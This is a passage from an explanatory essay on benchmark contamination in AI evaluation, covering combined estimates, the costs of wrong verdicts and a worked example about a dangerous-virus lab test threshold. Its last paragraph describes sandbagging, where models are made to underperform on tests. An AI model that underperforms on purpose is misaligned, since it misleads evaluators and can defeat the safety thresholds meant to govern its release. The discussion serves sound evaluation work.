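An evaluator can include this knowledge in the estimate. Suppose that earlier models in the same series gained about 5 points per generation on fresh tests, give or take 3. The new measurement of 6 points has the same uncertainty, so the two get equal weight, and the combined estimate is 5.5 with an error of about 2.1. The earlier gains must also come from fresh tests, because gains inflated by leaked questions would bias the combined estimate upward. General progress is also weak evidence that any particular score is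 accurate, since a model can be much better than its predecessor and still gain several points from leaked questions.

### The costs of a wrong verdict

A wrong verdict can affect more than a purchase. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, point out that the EU's AI Act relies on benchmarks to help classify general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Kearns warns that overestimates of ability can lead to premature use in medicine and harm patients. Which mistake is worse depends on what the test measures:

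| What a high score suggests | If the evaluator overlooks contamination | If the evaluator wrongly blames contamination |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous ability | Needless restrictions and delay | Release of a dangerous model without enough protection |
| A useful ability, such as diagnosis | Harm to people who rely on the model | Loss of a tool that would have helped them |
| Safe behavior | Release of an unsafe model | Delay of a safe one |

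The usual advice to be skeptical of high scores is therefore good for the last two kinds of test but risky for the first. It's reasonable to ask a developer who advertises an improvement for proof that the gain is not memorization. But when a score suggests that a model could help someone build a weapon, it's reasonable to start by assuming the ability is real.

Suppose the public test in the worked example measures skill at solving problems in laboratory work with dangerous viruses, and the developer has promised extra safeguards for any model with a true score of 75 or more. The new model's public score of 82 is well above the threshold, but its corrected score of 74 is just below it. A developer in a hurry might conclude from the corrected score that no extra safeguards are necessary.

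But the corrected score has an error of 3.7 points. If the errors follow a bell curve and there is no other evidence, there is about a 40% chance that the true score is at least 75. A false alarm is then only 1.5 times as likely as a real danger (60% against 40%). The safeguards are worthwhile if missing the danger would be more than 1.5 times as bad as adding them needlessly, which is surely true for a weapon that could kill many people.

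False alarms also do harm. Safeguards may block legitimate researchers and delay useful work, and staff who have reacted to several inflated scores may take the next warning less seriously. But a developer can remove a safeguard after a better test, while it cannot take back a model after publishing its weights.

Memorization can be part of the danger. A model's score overstates how much it could help an attacker if the model has learned only that the answer to question 17 is C. But a model that scores well because it trained on the laboratory protocols behind the questions may be able to pass those protocols on, and an evaluator who dismissed its score as contamination would overlook the knowledge that makes the model dangerous.

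A low score on fresh questions doesn't prove that a gain was false, either. Eriksson and colleagues note that people can program models to underperform on tests, a practice known as sandbagging. A model's score might then drop from the public test to the fresh one because it was made to underperform only on the fresh one. Before relying on a low score to release a model, the developer should check whether further training or asking the questions differently reveals more ability.
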